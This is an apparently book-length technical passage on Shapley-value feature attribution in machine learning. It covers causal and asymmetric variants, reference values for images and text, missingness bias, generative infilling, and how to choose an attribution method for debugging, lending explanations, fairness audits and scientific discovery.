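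An assumed causal order can change the attributions even when the feature placed first has no effect on the other. Suppose two independent binary features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model returns 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise (the XOR function). When the output is 1, each feature receives an attribution of 1/4. If the analyst assumes that feature 1 comes first, it receives 0 and feature 2 receives 1/2, although the data and the model are the same.

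Frye and colleagues tested the method on a neural network for the census income task described earlier. They put age, sex, race and native country before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Averaged over the data, the ordinary conditional value for sex was relatively small, but its asymmetric value was the largest of any feature and accounted for about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy.

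Frye and colleagues explain that sex predicts several later features, including occupation and working hours. But part of the result may reflect how the data are coded, because one later column, relationship, contains values such as "husband", which reveal a person's sex without being an effect of it in any interesting sense.

Reversing the order can also test for discrimination. Frye and colleagues simulated two sets of college admissions in which women applied more often to the more competitive department. In the second set, men also received more referrals, which raised their chance of admission but did not appear in the recorded data. Frye and colleagues trained a network on each set and put department before gender, so that gender received credit only for what it added once the department was known. That credit vanished for the first set but not for the second.

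The moving company's model would pass the same test, because lifting ability already determines the prediction before gender is added. The auditor therefore has to decide whether lifting ability is a legitimate criterion before choosing the order in which to add the features.

The causal order of features is seldom disputed in a time series, because earlier measurements come before later ones. For a network that detects epileptic seizures from one second of brain activity, the asymmetric Shapley values fell by a factor of roughly 100 after the first 25 of 178 time steps. The running total of these values at each step closely matched the accuracy of a separate model trained only on the data up to that step.

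### do-Shapley values

Causal Shapley values explain a model's output. Jung and colleagues use the same formula for the real outcome Y:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

In one example, a streaming company wants to know how discounts, bug reports and sales calls contribute to keeping customers. The company can run a model on any input, but it can't observe what would have happened under different conditions, so it has to infer the results of interventions from ordinary records.

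This is possible only if v(S) is identifiable, meaning that the causal graph and the distribution of the observed data determine it. If there are no hidden common causes, v(S) is always identifiable:

v(S) = Σ E[Y | x_S, x_absent] × Π P(x_i | features before i)

The sum is over the possible values of the absent features, and the product is over the absent features i. Each absent feature depends on the features before it in the causal order, including those the analyst has set. The kept features have no probability terms because their values no longer depend on their usual causes.

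Hidden common causes can make v(S) impossible to determine from observational data. In the earlier example with f = x₂, X₁ might affect X₂ while a hidden cause affects both. If raising X₁ by one unit raises X₂ by c, then v({1}) = 2c and the attributions are c and 2 − c. Any value of c is compatible with a correlation of 0.9, so more observational data would not help. The analyst would need an experiment or a further assumption.

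Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are identifiable if no feature is linked to one of its direct effects by a chain of hidden common causes. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that the values are identifiable if and only if the effect of intervening on each feature alone is identifiable. With 20 features, this requires 20 checks instead of up to about a million.

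Witter and colleagues also reduce the computation by skipping redundant interventions. Setting a feature has no further effect if every causal path from it to the outcome passes through another feature that is already set. In the first column of the worked example, setting X₂ makes setting X₁ irrelevant. Their algorithm finds the coalitions that can have different values and evaluates each once.

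In simulations with three features, Jung and colleagues tested how well their estimator ranked the features by do-Shapley value. The estimator fits one set of models for the outcome and another for the probabilities of the features, and it converges to the true values if either set is correct. For three causal graphs, its rankings had correlations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93 with the true rankings, while rankings by conditional Shapley values had correlations of −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52.

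These results show that the estimator can work when the graph is correct. They are weaker evidence against the conditional rule, because the comparison uses the do-Shapley values as the ground truth.

### Observing one feature and setting the rest

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that even someone interested in prediction needs causal knowledge to interpret an attribution. In their main example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose G to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The measurement is

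G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, in grams, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Y is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10.

Suppose the glucose reading is 130. From that alone, the probability of diabetes is about 18%. If the patient ate 100 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast, the probability falls almost to zero, because the meal explains the high reading. If the patient ate only 20 grams, it rises to 99%. Breakfast carbohydrate is a suppressor variable, like the noise reading discussed earlier, because it does not predict diabetes by itself but helps to interpret the glucose reading.

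For a very good model, the value function used in conditional attributions approaches v(S) = E[Y | x_S]. With this value function, the patient who ate 100 grams gets −8.8 percentage points for carbohydrate and −6.1 for glucose. A careless reader might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. But carbohydrate and diabetes both affect glucose, so observing glucose creates an association between them that does not otherwise exist, which Martin and Haufe call collider bias.

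Their remedy, causal context Shapley or cc-Shapley, observes the feature of interest but intervenes on the others. It replaces the usual change in v with

E[Y | X_i = x_i, do(X_S = x_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

and averages over coalitions with the usual Shapley weights. Setting the glucose reading by hand breaks its links with breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrate gets zero. Glucose still gets −6.1 points, because setting the breakfast and observing it have the same effect on how the doctor should read the test.

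The attributions no longer add up to the full change in probability, which is −15 points here. Martin and Haufe accept this loss of efficiency because the method has to treat the feature of interest differently from its context. They prove that a feature's attribution is zero if, according to the causal graph, the feature has no association with the outcome on its own.

Considering each feature alone would also avoid collider bias, but it would miss features that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with the product of two binary features. That example does not quite fit, because either feature alone changes the expected product, but the XOR example does show the problem.

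The other causal methods give different results for the breakfast example. According to Martin and Haufe, do-Shapley values are zero for both features, since neither causes diabetes. Causal Shapley values still make a large breakfast look protective, because they explain the model's output and the model uses carbohydrate to correct the glucose reading. A version of asymmetric Shapley values that uses the real outcome assigns zero to carbohydrate and a nonzero value to glucose.

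Martin and Haufe also tested cc-Shapley on real measurements of eight proteins whose causal graph they take as known. The task was to predict the amount of one protein, PKA. On its own, another protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with PKA. Ordinary Shapley values for PKC were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. This fits the theory, since colliders connect the two proteins in the graph. However, agreement with the one-feature analysis does not prove that the cc-Shapley attribution is right.

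The case for causal context is convincing if someone wants to learn about diabetes, but less so if they are checking the model. A good diagnostic model should lower its estimate after a large breakfast. An engineer would want an explanation to show that, and an attribution of zero to carbohydrate would hide it.

### When the graph is unknown or wrong

All of these methods require causal knowledge that the data often cannot supply. In the worked example, the three structures produce the same distribution of features, so no amount of data on those two features could distinguish them. Algorithms can sometimes recover a causal graph under further assumptions, but Frye and colleagues cite evidence that performance varies greatly between algorithms.

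A wrong causal graph leads to wrong credit. If X₂ causes X₁ but the analyst draws the arrow the other way, causal Shapley values give feature 1 a credit of 0.9 instead of 0, and asymmetric Shapley values give it 1.8.

Asymmetric values do worse here because they put all the weight on the assumed order, but they can correct a weakness of causal Shapley values. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) objects that causal Shapley values credit a feature for information it inherits. If X₁ causes X₂ and their correlation is 1, causal Shapley values give each feature 1 for the input (2, 2), even though X₂ only passes on the value of X₁. Asymmetric values give 2 to X₁ and 0 to X₂.

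There is little evidence on how much errors in the graph matter in practice. Witter and colleagues evaluated their algorithms on public datasets whose true graphs are unknown, so they learned graphs from the data and treated them as correct. Their experiments test the computation but not the causal conclusions, and the researchers leave for future work the question of how much a wrong graph changes the results. Until such tests exist, an analyst should compute the attributions under every plausible graph and treat the ones that change a lot as unsettled.

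### Effects on the output and on the outcome

Even with the right graph, a causal Shapley value describes how an intervention would change the prediction, which can differ from how it would change the outcome. In the breakfast example, giving a patient more carbohydrate changes the model's estimate of diabetes but not whether the patient has diabetes. Janzing and colleagues give the same warning about marginal attributions, noting that the Y in their equations is the program's output, not a property of the world.

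Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask when an effect on the output does indicate a cause of the outcome. They switch a binary feature from 0 to 1 with the other inputs fixed and average the change in the model's output over the data. They prove that this average is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, under four conditions:

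- The data include every relevant variable.
- The independences in the data are exactly those that the causal graph implies.
- The model gives the true probability of the outcome for any combination of features.
- No feature is an effect of the outcome.

The second condition rules out cases like XOR, where a direct cause on its own has no association with the outcome. The breakfast example violates the fourth condition, because diabetes affects the glucose reading.

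The first condition often fails. Cheng and colleagues give the example of ice cream sales, which rise along with drownings but don't cause them. Hot weather plausibly explains both. If temperature is missing from the data, a good model will use ice cream sales in its place, and raising the sales figure will raise the predicted number of drownings. Cheng and colleagues consider this an acceptable substitute for the missing cause. That may be reasonable for judging whether a model has picked up a real mechanism, but banning ice cream would not prevent drownings.

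## Reference values for images and text

In a table, a column such as income means the same thing in every row. In photographs, the top left corner may show sky in one and fur in the next, so splicing two of them produces a collage. Researchers have therefore tried many other ways to leave out a patch of an image or a word of a text. Most are versions of the rules in earlier sections:

| What stands in for the absent patch or word | Replacement rule |
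| --- | --- |
| Black, the dataset's mean colour, a mask token | Reference row |
| A blurred copy of the patch, or its own mean colour | Reference row computed from the explained input |
| Random noise | Marginal, with each pixel drawn separately from an invented distribution |
| The same patch of another training image | Marginal |
| An inpainted patch, or a word sampled to fit the rest of the text | Conditional |
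| Nothing (deletion) | None of the three |

A token is a word or part of a word, and a mask token is a special symbol that marks a gap. Tokens can also be deleted, because language models accept texts of different lengths. The value function is then the model's output for the shorter text.

Simple references are still in use. *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, a 2026 study of models that take both images and text, represents missing input with a black image and padding tokens, which normally fill out short inputs.

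### Features that match the reference

A feature that equals its reference value gets zero attribution. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) demonstrate this for images in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, using Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each pixel's accumulated gradient by its difference from the reference. With a black reference, the black parts of a killer whale get no attribution, even if the network relies on them.

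For example, suppose a model looks for a black patch beside a white one. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the model is f = x₂ − x₁, and the explained image is (0, 1). Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree for this model:

| Reference | Model's output for it | Black patch | White patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White, (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grey, (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
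| Furthest image, (1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The model gives the same output for the black, white and grey references, so that output can't be used to choose between them. The furthest image changes every pixel as much as possible, so pixels of any colour can receive attribution. But it is close to a photographic negative, and Sturmfels and colleagues object that it contains a lot of information about the original and so doesn't represent absence.

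They also give the example of using zero to stand for a missing blood sugar reading. The explanation then assigns no credit to a real reading of zero, although that level would be fatal.

Blurring has a milder version of the same problem. A pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when blurred, so the attributions favour edges and fine texture. Similarly, filling a patch with its mean colour hardly changes it if the patch is nearly uniform. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight simple fills, including black and several mean and median colours, on a photograph of a sticking plaster. None of the explanations ranked the plaster as the most important region. A better choice of colour may therefore not be enough, although one photograph can't show how common this problem is.

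Averaging over many training images keeps the method from completely missing pixels that match a reference image, because a pixel gets zero attribution only relative to the images that match it. However, the calculation needs more samples to converge.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared references by removing the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 images and measuring how far the network's output fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other references. The blurred reference also did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them. The test therefore seems to favour references that represent missing pixels the same way it does. Sturmfels and colleagues don't name a best reference.

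### Missingness bias in image classifiers

Blacking out part of an image can also change a prediction for reasons unrelated to what that part showed. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) calls this missingness bias and compares two kinds of network on 10,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides filters across the image and so needs a value for every pixel. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token, so the researchers could remove patches by dropping their tokens.

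When half of the patches were blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because it was reacting to the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and once a quarter of the image was removed, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones. The transformer kept most of its predictions, and those that changed were still related to the image.

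Other fills, including the mean colour, a random colour and random noise, gave similar results for ResNet-50. Blurring reduced the bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognize what was in a fully blurred image, so blurring doesn't remove the information either.

The bias also affected explanations. LIME, a relative of KernelSHAP, switches patches off at random and fits a linear regression to the model's outputs. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each pair of colours. The top-ranked patches agreed little more than they would have if the rankings were random. Blacking out patches in LIME's order changed ResNet-50's predictions no faster than blacking them out in random order. For the transformer, following the LIME ranking computed for that model changed predictions clearly faster than a random order did.

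Dropping tokens explains only part of the transformer's lower bias, because the transformer was also much less biased than ResNet-50 when both received blacked-out patches. An image with half of its tokens missing is still off-distribution for a transformer trained on complete images. Jain and colleagues found that the transformer they tested handles such inputs well, but other networks may not.

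In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) find the bias in transformers too. They fine-tuned a larger vision transformer to detect brain tumours. In one scan, blacking out irrelevant patches changed its answer from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They report the same kind of bias in the language model Llama-3.1-8B when it answers medical exam questions, and in XGBoost models for tabular data. XGBoost can accept missing values directly, but doing so seemed to make the bias worse on two of three datasets.

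Both groups measure how much the frequency of each predicted class shifts when features are removed. This measure can also penalize a model that behaves correctly. Suppose 60% of scans show a tumour. With every patch removed, the best guess is always "tumour", so the share of tumour predictions should rise from 60% to 100%. Sridhar and colleagues' formula would give this model a bias of ln(1/0.6) = 0.51. The problem matters less for ImageNet, where the classes are about equally common.

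### Removing words from text

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of removing words. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify the sentiment of film reviews and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They repeated the training with ten random seeds, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and measured how much accuracy fell. Every method removed the same tokens, so differences in accuracy came from the method.

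The two best methods were substituting a mask token and setting the model's attention mask so that the other words never draw on the removed one. Replacing a word's internal representation with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did. Deleting words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the attention mask did.

The conditional method, which averaged the predictions over words that a language model had sampled to fit the rest of the text, did worst. It was often more than 10 points behind the best method. This is surprising because, for an optimal classifier, the conditional rule gives the best possible prediction from the remaining words. The result suggests that the sampled words or the classifier were far from ideal. It also shows that plausible replacement words can still represent absence poorly.

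Hase and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs are a problem even though they show how the model actually behaves, because people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose BERT learns to rate the sentiment of single words and sees no mask tokens during this training. A word's attribution is then its score minus the mask token's score, but the mask token's score depends largely on the random seed and other training choices. If "decent" scores 0.6, its attribution is 0.3 when the mask token scores 0.3, and −0.1 when the mask token scores 0.7.

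Recent language models raise similar problems. *TabSHAP*, a 2026 method for explaining language models that read table rows as text, deletes whole fields rather than single tokens, because removing the "5" from "Age: 50" can leave "Age: 0". *LLM-Microscope*, a 2025 study, found that deleting punctuation and common function words consistently lowered several language models' accuracy, even when the deletions were limited to those GPT-4o had classified as harmless. The researchers conclude that these tokens help the models keep track of context. Some of the loss could also come from the text looking unusual after the deletions, and the test can't separate the two causes.

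### Training on inputs with parts removed

A model can learn to handle inputs with gaps if its training includes them. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its tokens. This improved accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out. This greatly reduced its bias, and LIME's rankings then beat random ones. The same training made little difference to the transformer.

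When a model is trained on texts with randomly masked words and unchanged labels, its best possible output for a masked text is p(y | x_S), the probability of the label given only the remaining words. The mask token comes to mean "unknown", and the attributions approach conditional ones. A word that the original model ignored can therefore get credit if it always occurs with one that model used.

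Even after the training, a patch that really is black still gets zero attribution if black also marks absent patches, because the input looks the same whether the patch is kept or removed. Using a mask token or dropping the patch avoids this, because neither looks like a real word or patch.

The more serious difficulty is that the model trained with gaps is a different model. This doesn't matter if it is also the one in use, as Hase and colleagues recommend. But Jain and colleagues warn that if an auditor retrains a model only to explain it, the explanation may not hold for the original. The change can be large. Hase and colleagues searched at random for the words whose removal most reduced BERT's confidence in its answers to yes-or-no questions. The best sets they found lowered it by 56 points in the ordinary model but only 32 in the one trained with gaps. They think unfamiliar inputs make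 it easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme.

An auditor can instead leave the model unchanged and train a surrogate to estimate its conditional value function, as with tabular data. Hase and colleagues object that a separate model may not reflect the one used for the task. The auditor also has to check how well the surrogate fits, particularly for inputs with large parts missing.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction, MCal, that needs much less computation. It leaves the network unchanged and applies a linear formula, Wz + b, to its raw output scores z. They fit W and b so that the corrected prediction for an incomplete input matches the network's original prediction for the complete one. The correction often reduced the bias more than retraining did. Retraining worked less well for language, leaving a bias of 0.15 and 0.17 on two sets of exam questions, compared with less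 than 0.03 on all six image and tabular datasets.

MCal still changes the model that the attributions describe, because the correction also applies to the complete input. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each proportion of missing features, but a patch that the network ignores could then get credit in the Shapley values, because adding it to a coalition can switch the calculation to another correction and so change v(S). Using a single correction for all coalitions avoids this, and they did so in their main test of explanations.

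### Generative infilling

A generative model can fill a gap with content that fits the surroundings. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) sample such fills and look for the regions whose replacement most changes a classifier's decision. As with tabular data, estimating the conditional value function requires averaging the classifier's output over many fills.

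Generated fills are not always realistic. Lindl and colleagues measured how far altered images were from real ones, using a standard score where lower is better. LaMa, the inpainting model they chose, scored 6.7, while filling each region with its mean colour scored 30.5. DeepFill, an older inpainting model, scored 56.5, worse than the flat colours. Newer diffusion models produce better fills than LaMa, but using them with LIME takes a lot of computation because LIME typically needs about 1,000 altered images per explanation.

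A good inpainting model can also put back what the analyst meant to remove. When Lindl and colleagues removed three rose hips from a photograph, a thin edge of each remained, and LaMa used the edges to redraw the rose hips. Removing an extra margin of 8 pixels prevented this. But under the conditional rule, redrawing the rose hips is correct if the edges show that they were there. The extra margin works by removing that evidence too, which means the analyst is now asking about a larger region.

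Large gaps are harder to fill. The 2025 paper *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn removed patches into the classifier's second-choice class. The researchers replace at most 50% of the image, because beyond that the generator often just adds another object. They also leave out classes that it can't draw well. Such a limit on the missing area isn't possible for Shapley values, which give equal weight to every coalition size, so about half of the weight falls on coalitions with most of the image missing.

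The main objection to infilling is that the generator's own assumptions enter the attribution. Suppose a classifier detects boats from the hull alone, and an image shows a hull on water. The output is 1 with a hull and 0 without, and 10% of all images contain one. If the hull is absent and the water is kept, one generator might draw a boat 70% of the time and another 20%:

| | Generator draws 70% boats | Generator draws 20% boats |
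| --- | --- | --- |
| v(∅) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| v({water}) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| v({hull}) | 1 | 1 |
| v({hull, water}) | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of water | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Attribution of hull | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The classifier is the same in both columns. Under the conditional rule, the right answer depends on how often scenes with water in the relevant population contain boats, which may differ from how often they do in the generator's training photographs.

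One check is to repeat the analysis with a different generator. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, a 2026 study, removes objects from scenes to compare what matters in descriptions by people and by vision-language models. The researchers first used Nano Banana 2, a diffusion model, then regenerated every image with a different type of inpainting model. The gap between people and models remained statistically significant. This supports the overall finding, but the credit for an object in any single image could still have changed.

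The 2024 paper *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* reports that, for language models, evaluations of attribution methods were consistent across different text generators but not across other ways of replacing tokens. However, generators trained on similar text can share mistaken assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

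## Choosing a replacement rule for the purpose and reporting it

Chen and colleagues propose choosing between the marginal and conditional rules based on the explanation's purpose. They call marginal attributions "true to the model", because only features the model uses can receive credit. They call conditional attributions "true to the data", because the credit follows the correlations among the features. They tested the proposal on one problem of each kind.

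### The loan test and the gene test

For the loan test, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default from the records of LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, reset up to ten features to their means in each order, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much further with the marginal ranking.

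No other ranking could have lowered the log-odds faster in this test than the marginal one. The log-odds are linear in the features, so, as before, the marginal attribution of feature i is b_i(x_i − mean_i), which is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the feature is reset to its mean. In the earlier linear example with weights of 2 and −3, resetting the first feature lowers the output by 2, its marginal attribution, although its conditional attribution is zero. The test does confirm that conditional values are a poor guide to how a model's output would change if one number in its input changed.

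The gene test was a search for genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated the drug response as the sum of the expression levels of 40 genes, chosen randomly from 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many weights to zero, and ranked the genes by average absolute attribution. At each position in the list, the conditional ranking had recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking.

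This is a fairer test, because the choice of the 40 genes did not depend on either rule. The conditional rule does well here because a Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Suppose genes 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, only gene 1 affects the response, and the Lasso keeps only gene 2, with a weight of 1. If both genes are standardized and normally distributed, the average absolute attributions are:

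| | Marginal | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gene 1, the real cause | 0 | 0.36 |
| Gene 2, the stand-in | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The conditional rule brings the real cause back into the ranking but still places the wrong gene above it. It would also give credit to a gene that has no effect but is correlated with a cause, so its success depends on how the genes are correlated.

Changing the model also helped, as marginal attributions recovered more causal genes from an elastic net than from the Lasso. An elastic net adds a second penalty that encourages correlated features to share their weight. Chen and colleagues report that this combination worked about as well as conditional attributions with the Lasso. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds. A scientist who is free to choose the model may therefore not need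 the conditional rule. Both tests used linear models, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether either approach is practical for other kinds of model.

### Debugging a model

An engineer looking for a fault wants to know which inputs a program uses and how. The marginal rule suits this purpose if the checks on spliced rows reveal no serious problem. Chen and colleagues consider it the best choice for most explanations, because most are meant to explain the model itself.

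The engineer may still mistake an attribution for the effect of changing a feature. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who is deciding whether to trust a model that predicts heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, age has a marginal attribution of −0.22. The doctor plots the attribution of age for many patients, sees that it is about zero at 53, and concludes that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were ten years older. This reasoning gave the wrong direction for one patient in the data. The attribution of age rose with age among similar patients, but the prediction fell when the researchers raised only that patient's age.

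Increasing a feature can raise its own attribution while lowering the prediction. For example, let f = 3x₁ − 4x₁x₂, where the features are independent and have a mean of 0. The attributions are 3x₁ − 2x₁x₂ for feature 1 and −2x₁x₂ for feature 2. When x₂ = 1, these become x₁ and −2x₁. If x₁ then rises by 1, its own attribution rises by 1, but the attribution of feature 2 falls by 2 and the prediction falls by 1. The marginal and conditional rules both give this misleading result because the features are independent.

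The problem disappears if the model is additive, that is, a sum of functions of one feature each. Few models are, but many may be nearly additive for a group of similar inputs. To check this, Günther and colleagues take the patient's 50 nearest neighbours, vary one feature for each of them, and plot the largest and smallest changes in the prediction beside the attributions. If the two curves are far apart, the attributions do not show the effect of the feature. An engineer who already knows which change matters can skip the attributions and run the model on the changed input.

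### Explaining a refused loan

A refused applicant is also asking about the lender's model, so the marginal rule is the better starting point. Under the conditional rule, the lender could cite a feature that the model does not use as a reason for the refusal.

The usual choice of comparison group creates another problem for the conditional rule. An applicant may learn more from a comparison with accepted applicants than from one with everybody. Suppose the lender accepts people with a predicted risk below 10%, and this applicant's risk is 30%. If the background contains only accepted applicants, the average prediction for any matching subset is below 10%. Under the conditional rule, v(S) therefore stays below 10% until the last feature is added, when it jumps to 30%. Each feature comes last in an equal share of the orderings, so the rule divides at least 20 points equally among the features,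 regardless of how the model uses them.

Günther and colleagues also summarize the European law on such explanations. Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization that uses the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. The General Data Protection Regulation also requires some form of explanation for fully automated decisions, for which Günther and colleagues cite the EU Court of Justice's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

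Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give the organizations using them enough information to interpret the output. After amendments in 2026, it applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into certain regulated products. The provisions that Günther and colleagues describe don't specify an attribution method, so a lender must be able to defend its choice of replacement rule and background data. US lenders must also give rejected applicants reasons.

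Applicants are likely to read a reason as advice. If debt has the largest attribution, an applicant may expect paying it off to lead to approval, but neither rule supports this. A counterfactual explanation is closer to what the applicant needs because it gives a similar set of inputs that the model would accept, but it can also mislead. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account whose bank tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She saves $5,000 a year and reapplies two years later, but by then she is 34, and the model might treat a 34-year-old differently.

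Their remedy is an explanation card, which states the conditions under which an explanation holds. In an example based on German credit data, the advice on the card is for an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 marks. The card also states that the advice holds for larger amounts, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and that a change of job or in the number of dependants could invalidate it. These conditions are easy to read off because the model is a decision tree. They would be harder to find for a large ensemble.

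### Auditing for a protected trait

The marginal rule is the relevant one for an auditor who wants to know whether a model directly uses a protected trait such as sex. Changing the trait and rerunning the model is a simpler test that doesn't depend on a background dataset. A developer who controls the model can also hide its reliance on the trait from marginal attributions, as earlier sections showed.

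Proxies, or features that stand in for the trait, are harder to detect. The marginal rule always assigns zero to a trait that the model does not receive, so Chen and colleagues suggest using the conditional rule to detect proxies.

However, a conditional attribution of zero does not show that a model's predictions are independent of a protected trait. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample in which x₁ is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the protected trait is x₂ = x₁², and the model is f = x₁. The marginal rule gives the trait zero because the model does not use it. The conditional rule also gives it zero, because the average prediction is 0 whether the trait is 1 or 4. But people with a trait of 4 score −2 or 2, while people with a trait of 1 score −1 or 1. If a lender approves scores above 1.5, half of the first group get loans and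 nobody in the second group does.

Mougan and colleagues therefore examine the attributions of all the other features. They train a classifier to predict each person's protected trait from these attributions and test it on new people. If it does better than chance, the attributions differ between the groups. If the attributions are unrelated to the trait, the predictions must be too, because each prediction is a constant plus the sum of its attributions. The test needs a flexible classifier. A linear one would miss the difference in the example above, since the attributions of x₁ are centred on zero in both groups.

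The test can also flag a model that gives people with the same inputs the same score, whichever group they belong to. In another example from Mougan and colleagues, the model is f = x₁ + x₂. One group tends to have high x₁ and low x₂, the other tends to have the reverse, and the totals have the same distribution in both. The attributions differ between the groups because the inputs do, and Mougan and colleagues count this as unequal treatment.

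### Scientific discovery

A scientist may care about a model only as a summary of the data. In that case, the gene test suggests either using conditional attributions if the model is sparse, or choosing a model that shares weight among correlated features. Chen and colleagues also suggest rewriting the model in terms of independent underlying factors. The two rules would then agree, but the scientist would have to work out what the factors mean.

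The main risk is a causal reading. Sarpong and Commey list three claims that have appeared in published work:

- A feature caused the prediction.
- Raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution.
- A feature with a larger attribution matters more for the underlying phenomenon.

They point out that none of these claims follows from a standard attribution without strong further assumptions. The third claim fails in the two-gene example because both rules rank the stand-in above the real cause. To establish causes, the scientist needs an experiment or a causal graph that others have reason to accept.

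*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one relies more on feature 1 and the other more on feature 2. A faithful ranking has to order the features differently for the two models, so it can't be stable, which would require the same order for both. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

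The purpose of the explanation can help determine which property to give up. Someone debugging a deployed model has little need for stability across undeployed models. A scientist would often do better to report the two features as tied.

### A study with analysts

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of value function matters to the people who read the explanations. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. They recruited 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, and collected 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets covering maternal health, income, payment fraud and two kinds of credit.

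For each case, participants saw a risk score from a logistic regression or a boosted-tree model. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest attributions, with short written reasons generated from them. The researchers assigned one of eight Shapley variants at random and did not tell participants which. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

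The table gives odds ratios adjusted for differences such as case difficulty and participant experience. The ratios for clarity are relative to the average explanation, and those for confidence and accuracy are relative to no explanation.

| Source of absent values | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference row of zeros | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Reference row of means | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
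| Uniform draws from each range | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal, whole rows | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Marginal, separate columns | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Marginal, rows chosen by the model's output | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| Conditional | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Rows that would change the decision | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |

Participants found the explanations clearest when each absent value was drawn separately from its own column. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that explanations true to the model may be easier to understand. But drawing whole rows is just as true to the model, and it scored only 1.18. The gap between the two methods is about one and a half standard errors and could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence for drawing columns separately. Drawing them separately also creates more unrealistic rows.

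The sixth row of the table casts some doubt on the advice to compare a refused applicant with accepted ones. Participants rated explanations as confusing when the background was selected by the model's output, and this comparison selects it the same way. However, they were reviewing other people's cases, and an applicant who wants to know why others succeeded might judge the comparison differently.

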